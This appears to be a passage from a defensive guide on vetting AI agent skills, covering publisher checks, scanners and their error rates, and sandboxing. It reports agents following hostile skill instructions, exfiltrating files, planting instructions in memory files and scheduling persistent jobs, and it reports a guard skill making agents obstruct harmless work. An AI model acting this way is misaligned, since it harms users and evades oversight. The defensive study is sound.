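**Publisher verification** links an account to an organisation. The registry typically gives the publisher a random code to add to the public records of its web domain, then checks for it there. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to add the code. GitHub's *About marketplace badges* describes a badge for apps whose owner has verified its domain, confirmed an email address and required two-factor authentication. The badge shows who controls the account, but an attacker can verify a lookalike domain just as easily, so a reviewer should check the domain as well as the badge.

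**Trusted publishing** links a release to the place where its developers built it. On the JavaScript registry npm, according to Datadog Security Labs, a package's owner registers an approved repository or automated workflow. When that workflow publishes a release, the registry gives it a credential that soon expires, so developers no longer need to store a long-lived password that someone could steal. But an attacker who can change the approved repository can still publish through it. ClawHub offers trusted publishing for plugin packages, but its workflow for skills still relies on a stored token.

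**Digital signatures** show whether a package has changed since its publisher signed it:

1. The publisher creates two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have.
2. The publisher's software computes a hash of the skill, a short value that changes if any part of any file changes.
3. The software uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash, and the publisher distributes the signature with the skill.
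4. The user's installer computes the hash of the files it received and checks the signature with the public key.

If the signature check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly these files. The user still needs a reliable way to learn who owns the key. If the public key comes from the same web page as the skill, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. The user also can't tell from a signature whether a thief used the private key, and the signature doesn't cover outside documents that the skill tells the agent to read.

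A valid signature does not mean that the signed content is harmless. The owner of the hightower6eu account could have validly signed all 677 of its malicious packages.

These checks also depend on the installer. A registry can publish a correct hash for every file, but the hashes give no protection if the user's software doesn't check them. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an April security advisory, reports that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing integrity checks. By July, OpenClaw's documentation described such a check for some plugin packages.

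**Transparency logs** make signing public. A signature can be valid even if its supposed author knows nothing about it, and a log gives the author a chance to find out:

1. When someone signs a release, the software sends a record of it to a public log that only accepts additions.
2. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log.
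3. The installer asks for proof that the release is in the log. The log supplies the few hashes needed to recalculate the final one, about 20 for a log with a million entries.
4. Independent monitors compare the final hash over time and with one another. They can detect whether the operator has deleted an entry or shown different logs to different people.

A log entry proves that the signing was publicly recorded, so a publisher who monitors the log can spot a release it did not make. If nobody monitors the log, the use of a stolen key can go unnoticed even though the log records it. OWASP's March text recommends transparency logs as a defense against supply chain compromise, but a buyer should ask whether a registry has one and who monitors it.

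### Tracing a skill to its publisher

If an employee asks to install a skill called "Google Workspace", the reviewer should start at Google's website, because a search on the registry may return an imitation first. If Google's documentation links to a skill, the reviewer can follow the link to the source repository and check that the registry listing names the same owner. She should then compare the files in the listing with those in the repository, because an imitation can copy the description and link to the genuine repository but contain different code.

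If Google does not link to the skill, the reviewer should treat it as the work of an unrelated author, whatever its name. Many useful skills for well-known products come from independent developers. The reviewer then has to judge the developer by looking for a history of maintained projects, contact details and other evidence that the account belongs to the person it names. The reviewer should require more evidence for a skill that needs access to company email than for one that formats dates.

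An account with no history before the skill appeared is a reason to wait or look for an alternative. The reviewer should also check what else the account has published. For example, someone who saw one of hightower6eu's finance skills could have found hundreds of others on unrelated subjects, published within days of each other.

### Why downloads and other listings are weak evidence

A high download count does not show that anyone examined the skill. The 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February averaged 238 downloads each, enough to make a new skill look established. OWASP wrote in March, without giving a source, that five of ClawHub's seven most downloaded skills were malware at the height of the infections. Rotifer, a small maker of scanning tools, reports that ClawHub delisted its most popular skill after 311,000 downloads.

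Publishers can also inflate the numbers. ClawHub's rules prohibit fake accounts and programs that install a skill repeatedly, and Vercel removes duplicate installs from its counts every hour. These measures make manipulation harder, but outsiders cannot tell how much still happens. Even so, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* tells users to consider downloads and stars as "trust signals".

The same person can publish a skill on two registries, so a second listing is not necessarily independent support. As evidence for its entry on cross-platform reuse, OWASP states in its March text that malicious skills were "ported across ClawHub, skills.sh". A user who looked up one of these ClawHub skills on skills.sh would have found the same attacker's work and might have been reassured. OWASP does not name the skills or the accounts behind them, so the extent of the practice is unclear.

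The two sites that Liu and colleagues studied index public repositories without vetting them, so a publisher can sometimes get two unreviewed listings from one repository without submitting the skill twice.

The lack of a warning on another registry is weak evidence that a skill is safe, unless that registry checked the same version and would have published a bad result. A ban or a confirmed finding of malicious behavior elsewhere is much more useful. A reviewer who finds one should reject the skill and check whether the company has installed anything else from the same publisher.

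### Public registries and private catalogues

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) advises against using public marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work. The security consultancy recommends that organisations instead keep their own catalogue of approved skills and control who can add or update them. It maintains a public collection of reviewed skills, so it has some interest in the approach, but the advice follows standard practice for software packages.

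| | Public registry | Private catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Usually free to use, though the company pays for any incident | Staff time for every skill and update, and for running the catalogue |
| **Delay** | Minutes | Hours to weeks, depending on the reviewers |
| **Coverage** | Tens of thousands of skills | Only skills that staff have requested and reviewers have approved |
| **Who reviews** | Mostly the registry's automated checks | Named people who know the company's data and systems |

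Trail of Bits gives no figures for cost or delay, but a company can estimate its own. If it approves 60 skills and each takes three hours to review, the initial work takes 180 hours. If half of the skills get an update each month and each update takes 30 minutes to check, maintenance adds 15 hours a month. A company that needs only ten skills can easily keep up with the reviews, but one whose staff want hundreds may have to rank requests by how many people need each skill.

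The software can be inexpensive. pkg.go.dev's *SkillHub* (2026) describes a free registry that an organisation can run on its own computers, and a small team could use a restricted code repository. Anthropic also lets organisations manage plugins for their users.

A private catalogue protects the company only if someone reviews what goes into it. One that automatically copies new skills from ClawHub has the same risks as ClawHub, and staff will assume a colleague has checked the skills. The catalogue should hold its own copy of each approved version, because a link to a public listing lets the publisher change what staff install after approval.

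With central approval, one mistake can also affect the whole company. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account could distribute a malicious skill to everyone through a source they trust. Requiring a second person to approve each addition reduces both risks and prevents employees from approving skills they wrote or requested themselves.

The main practical drawback of reviewing skills is delay. Staff who wait three weeks for a simple skill may copy one from a public site, leaving the company with an unreviewed skill it does not know about. A fast route for low-risk requests would help, such as requests for skills that contain only instructions, refer to no outside documents and run on agents without access to confidential data. For all other requests, the company can block installation from public registries on its computers and give staff a deadline for a decision.

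## Reviewing and scanning a skill before installation

A reviewer who knows who published a skill still has to find out what it does. The most direct way is to read its files, which automated scanners can search in seconds. But scanners miss some malicious skills and flag many harmless ones, so a company also has to decide how much to rely on scan results.

### Reading a skill in order

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill for editing presentations. Its instructions told the agent to run a backup script after every edit, and the script sent the finished presentation to an outside server. Read separately, the instructions look like a sensible precaution and the script looks like an ordinary upload. The problem is obvious to a reviewer who reads both and has already noted that editing slides needs no network access.

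The reviewer should open the files in a text editor, with no agent running, and take them in this order:

1. Write down the skill's purpose in one sentence, then list the files, network addresses and credentials that the job should need.
2. Read all of SKILL.md, including the header and any prerequisites. Adversa AI advises treating any instruction to paste a command into a terminal as hostile until proven otherwise. Question any compulsory step that the purpose does not explain.
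3. List every bundled file and find the instruction that uses it. Read the scripts. If a file is unreadable, such as a compiled program, ask for its source or reject the skill.
4. List the packages the skill installs, their versions and the further packages they bring in. Check them for known flaws and remove any that the skill does not use.
5. Open every outside document that the skill tells the agent to read, review it as part of the skill, and save a copy.
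6. Compare the access that the skill declares, and the access that its scripts actually use, with the list from step 1. Look for anything that would outlast the task, such as a scheduled job or a change to the agent's memory files.
7. Decide whether the function is worth the access.

The first step is easy to skip, but an experiment in *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it matters a great deal. Their scanner uses a small language model, which first works out from SKILL.md what the job should require and then judges the rest of the skill against that. In one benchmark, it caught 96.1% of the malicious skills with the first stage and 29.2% without it. People reason better than small models, but they also need something to compare the skill with.

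For the final step, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, offer a formula. They score a skill from 0 to 3 on how easily outside text could redirect it (*I*), how sensitive its data is (*D*), how hard its actions are to undo (*U*), how far the harm could spread (*B*) and how much more dangerous it becomes alongside other skills (*C*). The total runs from 0 to 10:

Score = (2*I* + 1.5*D* + 1.5*U* + 2*B* + 2*C*) / 2.7

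Their example is a skill that deletes emails matching a user's request. It scores 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for a total of 7.2, or high risk. If the skill archived the emails instead, *U* would fall to 1 and the total to 6.1, or medium risk. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, so the total is better for comparing skills than for setting a fixed limit. Scoring the parts separately also helps a reviewer see which change to ask for before rejecting a useful skill.

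### Four kinds of automated check

| Check | How it works | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Searches files for known phrases, function calls and package versions | Known malware, risky commands, packages with published flaws | Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, and the reason for anything it finds |
| Data-flow analysis | Traces data from its source to its destination | A password that reaches the network after several steps | Programming languages it does not support, and values that exist only when the skill runs |
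| Language model as judge | Reads the skill and compares its purpose with its contents | Harmful instructions in ordinary language, and undeclared functions | What the code does when it runs |
| Observation in a sandbox | Runs the skill with fake data and records its actions | Files opened, commands run and addresses contacted | Anything the test does not trigger |

NVIDIA's free scanner, *SkillSpector*, checks a skill against 64 patterns, including several that trace data flows, according to its May 2026 documentation. In an optional second stage, a language model reviews the findings. SkillSpector does not run the skill and cannot analyse compiled code or text inside images, so a person has to check those.

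**Pattern rules** are fast and give the same answer every time. Their main weakness is that they can flag a skill that mentions an attack without carrying one out. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, gives an example from Workloft, a company that runs its own AI agents. The scanner, SkillSpector, reported prompt injection in an official plugin, but the flagged line was a warning that told the agent to ignore injected instructions.

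**Data-flow analysis** can separate some of these cases, because a warning does not send data anywhere. But it ordinarily examines only code, and in the presentation skill the instructions chose the file while the script sent it. Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called SCS to follow data through both instructions and code. A language model translates each instruction into a simple program statement, and SCS joins these statements to the skill's code in a single graph. It then labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and what the skill can do with it. Fixed rules, rather than the model, decide which combinations are dangerous. The five models tested translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 sample instructions correctly, so the translation step still introduces errors.

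**A language model as judge** is the best of the three at finding harmful prose. Hossain and colleagues compared scanners on 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. SkillVetBench's judge flagged all 19 malicious skills that relied on prompt injection, while the marketplace scanner ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal none. Across all 78 malicious skills, SkillVetBench missed none, the best competing research tool missed 15%, ClawScan 52% and VirusTotal 67%.

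The perfect score is based on only 78 malicious skills, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. The paper also reports no false alarms but a precision of 0.96, which would mean about three false alarms among the 22 harmless skills. The choice of model matters even more, since detection rates ranged from 35% to 95% in a comparison of four judging models. A buyer should therefore ask which model produced a vendor's figures and whether the product uses the same one.

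Judges can also disagree about the same skill. SkillVetBench rated a Windows desktop-control skill malicious with high confidence, while ClawHub's own review rated it suspicious with medium confidence. Both reviews gave reasons under the same five headings (purpose, scope of instructions, installation, credentials, and lasting effects or privileges), and these reasons are more useful to a reviewer than the verdict.

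**Running a skill in a sandbox** can settle whether a suspicious instruction leads to a harmful action. In a companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) ran flagged skills with both ordinary and hostile requests. They changed a verdict from suspicious to malicious only if the logs recorded a specific harmful act. With one skill for a social media site, the agent scheduled ten jobs in 29 seconds after a hostile request, each set to run every minute. Those jobs could have continued after the session ended.

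The agent in that test used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model that may have behaved more erratically than a current one would. The sandbox also received only skills that two earlier checks had flagged, so it could not catch anything those checks had missed. Running every skill in the sandbox would avoid this but take much longer. Even then, an attack that waits for a certain date could pass a short test, as the USENIX study of confirmed malicious skills found.

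### How often scanners are wrong

Ou and colleagues tested eight scanner configurations, including their own, on several collections of skills. One collection, MalSkillBench, has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Another contains the 157 malicious skills confirmed in the USENIX study, along with 299 harmless ones.

| Scanner | MalSkillBench: caught | MalSkillBench: false alarms | 157 confirmed skills: caught | 299 harmless skills: false alarms |
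|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, rules only | 48% | 21% | 16% | 14% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 64% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 26% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 91% | 46% | 82% | 26% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 91% | 23% | 87% | 17% |
| SkillWard | 61% | 1% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Skill Vetter | 88% | 51% | 89% | 24% |
| SKILLLITE | 87% | 5% | 74% | 5% |

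SkillSpector's rules flagged confirmed malicious skills barely more often than harmless ones. SkillWard raised almost no false alarms but missed 93% of the confirmed attacks. A vendor could make either product look good by quoting only its false-alarm rate or only its miss rate. SKILLLITE has the best balance between the two rates, though its own developers ran the test.

A better language model helps SkillSpector find more attacks but does not necessarily remove false alarms. Ou and colleagues used the small GPT-4.1-nano, which partly explains their results with the language-model stage. Zhao and colleagues tested SkillSpector with five larger models on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. It caught 88% of the malicious skills on average, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 51% of the harmless ones. On average, 63% of its flags were correct. NVIDIA reports that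 about 87% of flags are correct with the language-model stage, but does not name a test set.

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector's rules over 107 skills, plugins and configuration sets at Workloft in November. They treated the scanner as untrusted software, pinning it to one version and running it without network access or keys. The scanner produced 276 high or critical findings. They read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, four of them about older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 (97.5%) were false positives from material such as documentation, test files and removal instructions.

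Alfred and Bob also planted ten malicious skills. A rule that blocked anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them. It missed the tenth because SkillSpector's data-flow tracking did not cover the script's programming language. The same rule would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, or 38%. The 16% detection rate on confirmed attacks is a better guide to what SkillSpector's rules catch in a public registry, because Alfred and Bob wrote the ten planted skills themselves as examples of known attack types.

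In Adversa AI's tests, each scanner flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills. The scanner that ranks highest publicly flagged 1,753 of 4,000, or 44%. Adversa AI and Trail of Bits each got harmful test skills past every scanner they tried. Published detection rates therefore describe how scanners perform against attackers who have not prepared to evade the scanners.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

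Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills from a public registry and 16 are malicious, the rate the USENIX study confirmed. If the scanner catches 90% of malicious skills, it finds about 14. If it flags 9% of the 9,984 harmless skills, it raises about 900 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. At ten minutes per warning, staff would spend about 150 hours reviewing the warnings to find the 14 malicious skills.

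In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are correct is:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If a scanner flags 62% of harmless skills, the top of Adversa AI's range, it produces about 6,200 warnings, of which only one in 430 is correct.

The true rate of malicious skills may well be higher than 16 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues used SCS to search 66,157 ClawHub skills from April 2026, then ran and manually reviewed the candidates. They confirmed 627 as malicious, or 95 in 10,000. The USENIX team's follow-up checks suggest an upper figure of about 400 in 10,000 for its own two sites, if every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious. The table keeps detection at 90% and changes the other two rates:

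| Malicious skills per 10,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms at 9% | Share correct | False alarms at 62% | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 899 | 1.6% | 6,190 | 0.2% |
| 95 | 86 | 891 | 8.8% | 6,141 | 1.4% |
| 400 | 360 | 864 | 29% | 5,952 | 5.7% |

In every row, most warnings are wrong. The middle row depends heavily on two publishers, who accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. All of their skills were gone from ClawHub by mid-July, and without them the rate of malicious skills would have been about 11 in 10,000. The chance that a warning is right can therefore change within weeks, as a malicious campaign begins or a registry removes one.

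This effect doesn't show up in most benchmarks because they contain similar numbers of malicious and harmless skills. On Zhao and colleagues' evenly split benchmark, 80% of SCS's warnings were correct. When they ran SCS on ClawHub, they could confirm only 627 of its 2,473 warnings, or 25%.

How much a clean result lowers the risk depends on the scanner's detection and false alarm rates. With 90% detection and 9% false alarms, fewer than 2 of the roughly 9,100 skills that pass are malicious, so a skill that passes is about a ninth as likely to be malicious as an unscanned one. With the rates that Ou and colleagues measured for SkillSpector's rules on confirmed attacks, about 13 of the 16 malicious skills would pass, and a skill that passed would be almost exactly as likely to be malicious as an unscanned one.

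These calculations assume that staff pick skills at random. A warning about a skill from an unknown account that published fifty others on the same day is much more likely to be correct than a warning about a long-established vendor's plugin. The reviewer should check the publisher first and take it into account when interpreting the scan result.

### When harmless skills become dangerous together

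As with MCP servers, the risk from skills depends on everything the agent can use in one session. For example, an agent can leak a file if one skill reads local files and another sends data to a web service, even though neither skill could leak the file by itself.

In *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real skills. They drew on 4,000 public skills and looked for eight kinds of harm, such as stolen credentials and damaged files. About 98% of the skills they selected passed each of three scanners when checked alone. They then ran unmodified pairs in a sandbox with a request describing only a harmless task. Harm occurred in 17% of pairs chosen for their complementary functions and in 3% of random pairs.

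The 17% figure reflects what someone could achieve by deliberately combining skills, while the 3% figure is closer to what might happen by accident. Both depend on the model, because nothing happens unless it connects the two functions.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how many risky pairs of skills a registry contains. They listed each skill's abilities, such as reading files or using the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automated check flagged 22% of them. Human reviewers examined a sample of 200 flagged cases and judged about one in five to be a real risk. From this, the researchers projected that about 4% of all the pairs were risky.

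Twenty skills form 190 pairs, of which about eight would be risky at the 4% rate. That is too many pairs to review by hand, and larger groups can create risks that no pair has. It is easier to record whether the whole set lets the agent read private data, receive text from strangers, send data out or run commands. The reviewer should update this record whenever someone requests a new skill. Wang and colleagues' software does a similar check in under a millisecond.

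Skills can also affect how an agent treats other skills. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found that, with most of the models they tested, an endorsement from one skill led agents to install a harmful one more than 83% of the time. An approval process should not let an agent install a skill on another skill's recommendation.

In their final experiment, Wang and colleagues asked agents to download and run an outside file. In 39 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 always started to do so. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison that changed only the installed skills, agents complied most often when they had no skills, in 17 of 18 trials. The agents' built-in tools were enough to carry out the request. A company whose agents have unrestricted command-line access will therefore gain little from separating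 skills until it also limits those tools.

### Whether a scan should block installation

NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends using scan results as a release gate, so that any critical or high finding blocks a skill until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. The gate prevents employees from installing a skill without a scan or dismissing a warning because they are busy. It would have stopped nine of Workloft's ten planted skills.

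Adversa AI recommends treating scans as advice only. In its view, a gate that blocks much legitimate work will not last, because developers will make it advisory, then ignore it, and finally delete it. Churchill agrees that companies should never let a scanner block skills automatically. In September, SkillSpector marked 15 of Workloft's 53 skills "do not install", and almost all of them were official plugins from the agent's vendor.

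Less than six weeks later, Workloft added a gate anyway. Its script stops on any high or critical finding, but Alfred and Bob explain that a block means "a human looks now", not rejection. NVIDIA's rule also lets a person accept a finding. Much of the dispute is therefore about who acts on a warning and how quickly. NVIDIA's advice is also easier to follow for a skill's author than for a company installing somebody else's skill. The author can rewrite an unclear description or upgrade a package, while the company can usually only accept the finding, ask for a change or look for another skill.

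Given these error rates, holding a flagged skill for review seems better than rejecting it automatically or letting staff ignore the result. Automatic rejection would have blocked 38% of Workloft's harmless items, while staff who could ignore the scanner would probably miss a correct warning among the false ones. Automatic rejection still makes sense for a few findings that are rarely wrong, such as an exact match with a skill already confirmed as malicious.

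The gate should use individual findings instead of a total score. According to its May documentation, SkillSpector adds 25 points for a high finding, multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts, and advises against installation only above 50. A skill whose only finding is rated high therefore scores at most 32.5 and passes. In Workloft's test, the default score threshold would have passed four of the ten planted skills.

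A person should still approve a skill with no findings, given how many confirmed attacks pass scanning. Adversa AI also recommends that scanners report "incomplete" separately from "pass" and "fail", so that a file the scanner could not open does not count as clean. The gate should also hold skills whose scans are incomplete.

Holding flagged skills for review works only if reviewers have time to read the findings. A company can check this by scanning the skills it already uses before it starts holding any. If one rule produces most of the false alarms, the company should narrow that rule or record its known exceptions. Workloft's nightly scan, for example, sends alerts only for findings that nobody has reviewed yet.

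## Limiting what a skill can do

A skill that passes review may still be hostile, contain a flaw that others can exploit, or include an instruction the model misunderstands. Limiting the agent's actions reduces the harm in all three cases. Software outside the model must enforce these limits because, in tests, models often followed harmful instructions in skills.

### How often models follow harmful skills

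*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 attack cases built around 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is in the skill's instructions or in surrounding material, such as helper scripts or saved notes. After each run, a program checks the files and records the agent left for signs of the unsafe action.

| Agent | Model | Acted unsafely | Completed the task |
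|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |

Even the safest combination of agent and model acted unsafely in 24 of the 155 cases. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but acted unsafely in 41.8% of cases. Attacks that used misleading context, such as a false example or source, succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, while attacks that tampered with the programs an agent runs succeeded 19.2% of the time.

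These rates come from attacks written for the test, so they do not show how often skills cause harm in ordinary use. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) instead used 263 risky skills from public registries and told every agent to put the user's goals above the skill's instructions. The safest combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, still acted unsafely in 17.1% of cases, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 52.9%.

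Codex with GLM-5.1 acted unsafely in 18.6% of cases in this second test, compared with 50.3% in SkillSafetyBench. The different attacks and the added warning could both explain the gap, so a buyer should not treat either figure as a fixed property of the product. Both tests also predate the newest models.

Recognising a risk does not always stop an agent. In 8.0% of cases, the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the danger but went ahead, or warned the user too late. Agents were also unsafe more often when the danger depended on what the user had authorised (35.6%) than when the skill was plainly malicious (22.0%). A model often cannot tell from a skill's text what the user has authorised.

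Liu, Hui and colleagues gave four models a "guard skill" that taught them to spot risks. When the agent loaded it before every task, the unsafe rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 20.5% to 7.2%, but the four models obstructed an average of 22.5% of harmless skills. When the agents could choose whether to load it, they obstructed only 1.9%, but the protection was much weaker.

### Declared and enforced permissions

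A declared permission is an author's statement of what a skill needs. An enforced permission is a limit that software applies whatever the skill or the model asks for. The Agent Skills format has no fields for file or network limits, so enforcement depends on the agent product:

| Product | Default or announced protection | What users or administrators must do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On Pro, Max and Team plans, an automated check reviews actions and blocks risky ones | Set stricter rules where needed, and check the default on enterprise plans |
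| OpenClaw | Commands run on the user's computer without prompts, and the sandbox is off | Turn on the sandbox and restrict files and tools |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw, an add-on for OpenClaw | A policy file limits network and file access | Review the default list and approve any further addresses |
| Windows | Microsoft announced process isolation for agents in June, for release in early preview | Use agents whose developers have adopted it |

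The Windows feature restricts the files and network that a process can reach, according to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026).

These protections apply to a whole agent, session or process, not to an individual skill. The host can detect that the model has requested a file, but it cannot reliably determine which loaded skill prompted the request. If the host gives the session every permission that any loaded skill needs, each skill can use the others' permissions. It is safer to run a sensitive skill in a separate agent with only the access that skill needs.

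OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains how to give each agent its own sandbox and list of tools. However, agents that share one installation can message each other by default, and an agent outside the sandbox can read the sessions of one inside it. An administrator has to turn off both kinds of access to isolate the agents.

A setting can look like a limit but enforce nothing. OpenClaw's security audit warns users when they have configured a sandbox but left it off, and when entries in their list of blocked commands look effective but match only exact command names. The best check is to ask the agent to open a harmless test file outside its permitted folder and confirm that the host refuses.

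### Separate credentials

The weather incident described earlier is a reason to give each skill its own credential. Separate credentials limit what a thief can gain by stealing one, and the company can cancel a stolen credential without interrupting other work.

Giving each skill a separate credential for each service adds administrative work, since someone has to issue, renew and cancel each one. Twenty skills that each use two services need 40 credentials. Separating them doesn't help if the host keeps them all in one file that every script can read. Ideally, the host holds the credential and adds it to approved requests, so neither the model nor the script sees it.

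Short-lived credentials further limit the damage from theft. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes an option that runs an agent's coding work on a temporary cloud machine, with credentials that expire after ten minutes. A thief can still misuse a credential before it expires, and can do serious damage in seconds if it permits deletion. Each credential therefore also needs narrow permissions.

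### Permitted network addresses

A list of permitted addresses prevents a skill from sending data anywhere else. OWASP recommends listing specific domains instead of using a single switch for all network access. But when a skill needs a new address for legitimate work, that work stops until someone approves the address.

NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes an add-on that intercepts an agent's requests to addresses that are not on an approved list. An operator can approve additional addresses. The default list includes GitHub and Telegram, where an attacker can also have an account, so a company should remove any service its agents do not need from the list.

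Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes two failures of this kind:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork permitted connections to Anthropic's own service. Researchers showed that an attacker with an account there could receive a user's files.
- Salesforce's list of trusted addresses included a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data in a demonstration.

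A list of allowed domains works best when the host also controls which account the agent uses on each one. Someone must review the list regularly and remove domains the company no longer uses or controls.

### File limits and protected memory

File limits stop a skill from reading unrelated documents or changing files it only needs to read. A skill that summarises reports, for example, needs to read a few reports but not change them. The main drawback is inconvenience when a task legitimately needs another folder.

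These limits must cover every way an agent can access a file. In a case Willison describes, Google's Antigravity editor blocked its file-reading tool from opening a protected file, but the agent read the file through the command line. An optional OpenClaw setting that confines file tools to the agent's workspace has the same weakness if the agent can also run unrestricted commands. A sandbox addresses this weakness by restricting the commands too.

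Identity and memory files need stricter protection because an agent reads them in every session. In OpenClaw, these include SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, and MEMORY.md, which stores what it has learned. OWASP reports that skills in the ClawHavoc campaign wrote hostile instructions into both files. Those instructions could keep affecting the agent after the user removed the skill.

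Making the files read-only prevents this but also stops the agent from remembering anything new. Having a person approve each change is less restrictive. If the agent has a separate memory tool, the host must apply the same rule to it, because a skill can prompt the model to save a harmful instruction without opening the file itself. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) also recommends checking regularly for unexpected standing instructions and newly trusted sources, and keeping a backup for rebuilding the agent.

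### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a script can do even if nobody foresaw the attack. Once enabled, OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no network access, runs without administrator rights and cannot change its own system files. By default, it also cannot access the agent's workspace.

Such tight limits also break many useful skills. A skill that downloads exchange rates fails without network access, and one that edits a spreadsheet needs access to the folder that contains the file. Each exception weakens the sandbox, so an administrator should grant access to only the folder or address the skill needs, never the whole home directory.

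A sandbox also doesn't cover every part of the agent. OpenClaw's plugins run inside its main program, so users have to trust them as much as OpenClaw itself. By default, agents with the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and services, so data could leave despite the sandbox unless an administrator restricts the tool to the current conversation.

Running the agent on a separate virtual machine or computer gives stronger protection because it keeps the agent away from the user's everyday files. However, the company has to maintain another machine, and the benefit disappears if someone signs in to their usual email account on it.

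### Human approval

Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending a message outside the company. It takes time and attention, and it fails when people approve requests without reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

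The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product outperforms manual review. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for fewer approvals. In real use, people rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A company could ask staff to approve the plan and any irreversible step, and rely on fixed limits for routine actions.

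Automated approval has weaknesses too. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the protection that auto mode adds.

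Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### A manifest for the report-summarising skill

OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* is a proposed standard for permission manifests. It requires a skill's name, version, description, permissions and risk level, and a hash of the skill's contents. It also has fields for scan results and for a signature, which is expected on skills in production.

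A minimal manifest for the analyst's skill, covering two reports, might look like this, with a real hash in the last line:

```yaml
name: report-summary
version: 1.0.0
description: "Summarises quarterly reports for the finance channel"
permissions:
  files:
    read:
      - ~/reports/q3/sales.txt
      - ~/reports/q3/costs.txt
      - ~/skills/report-summary/style-guide.md
    write: []
    deny_write: [SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md]
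  network:
    allow: []
    deny: "*"
  shell: false
  tools: [read_file, extract_figures, post_message]
risk_tier: L2
content_hash: "sha256:HASH_OF_APPROVED_PACKAGE"
```

The original skill ran its script through the command line. OWASP's example can only allow or deny command-line access as a whole, and allowing it would permit far more than this one script. The manifest therefore assumes that a developer has turned the script into a tool called extract_figures, which the host runs in a sandbox. The skill needs no network access of its own because the chat company's server posts the message.

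Suppose the host enforces this manifest and the model asks to read the sales report:

1. The host confirms that read_file is on the list of tools.
2. It works out the file's real location, in case the requested path is a shortcut to another folder.
3. It finds that location on the read list and passes the request to the file server.
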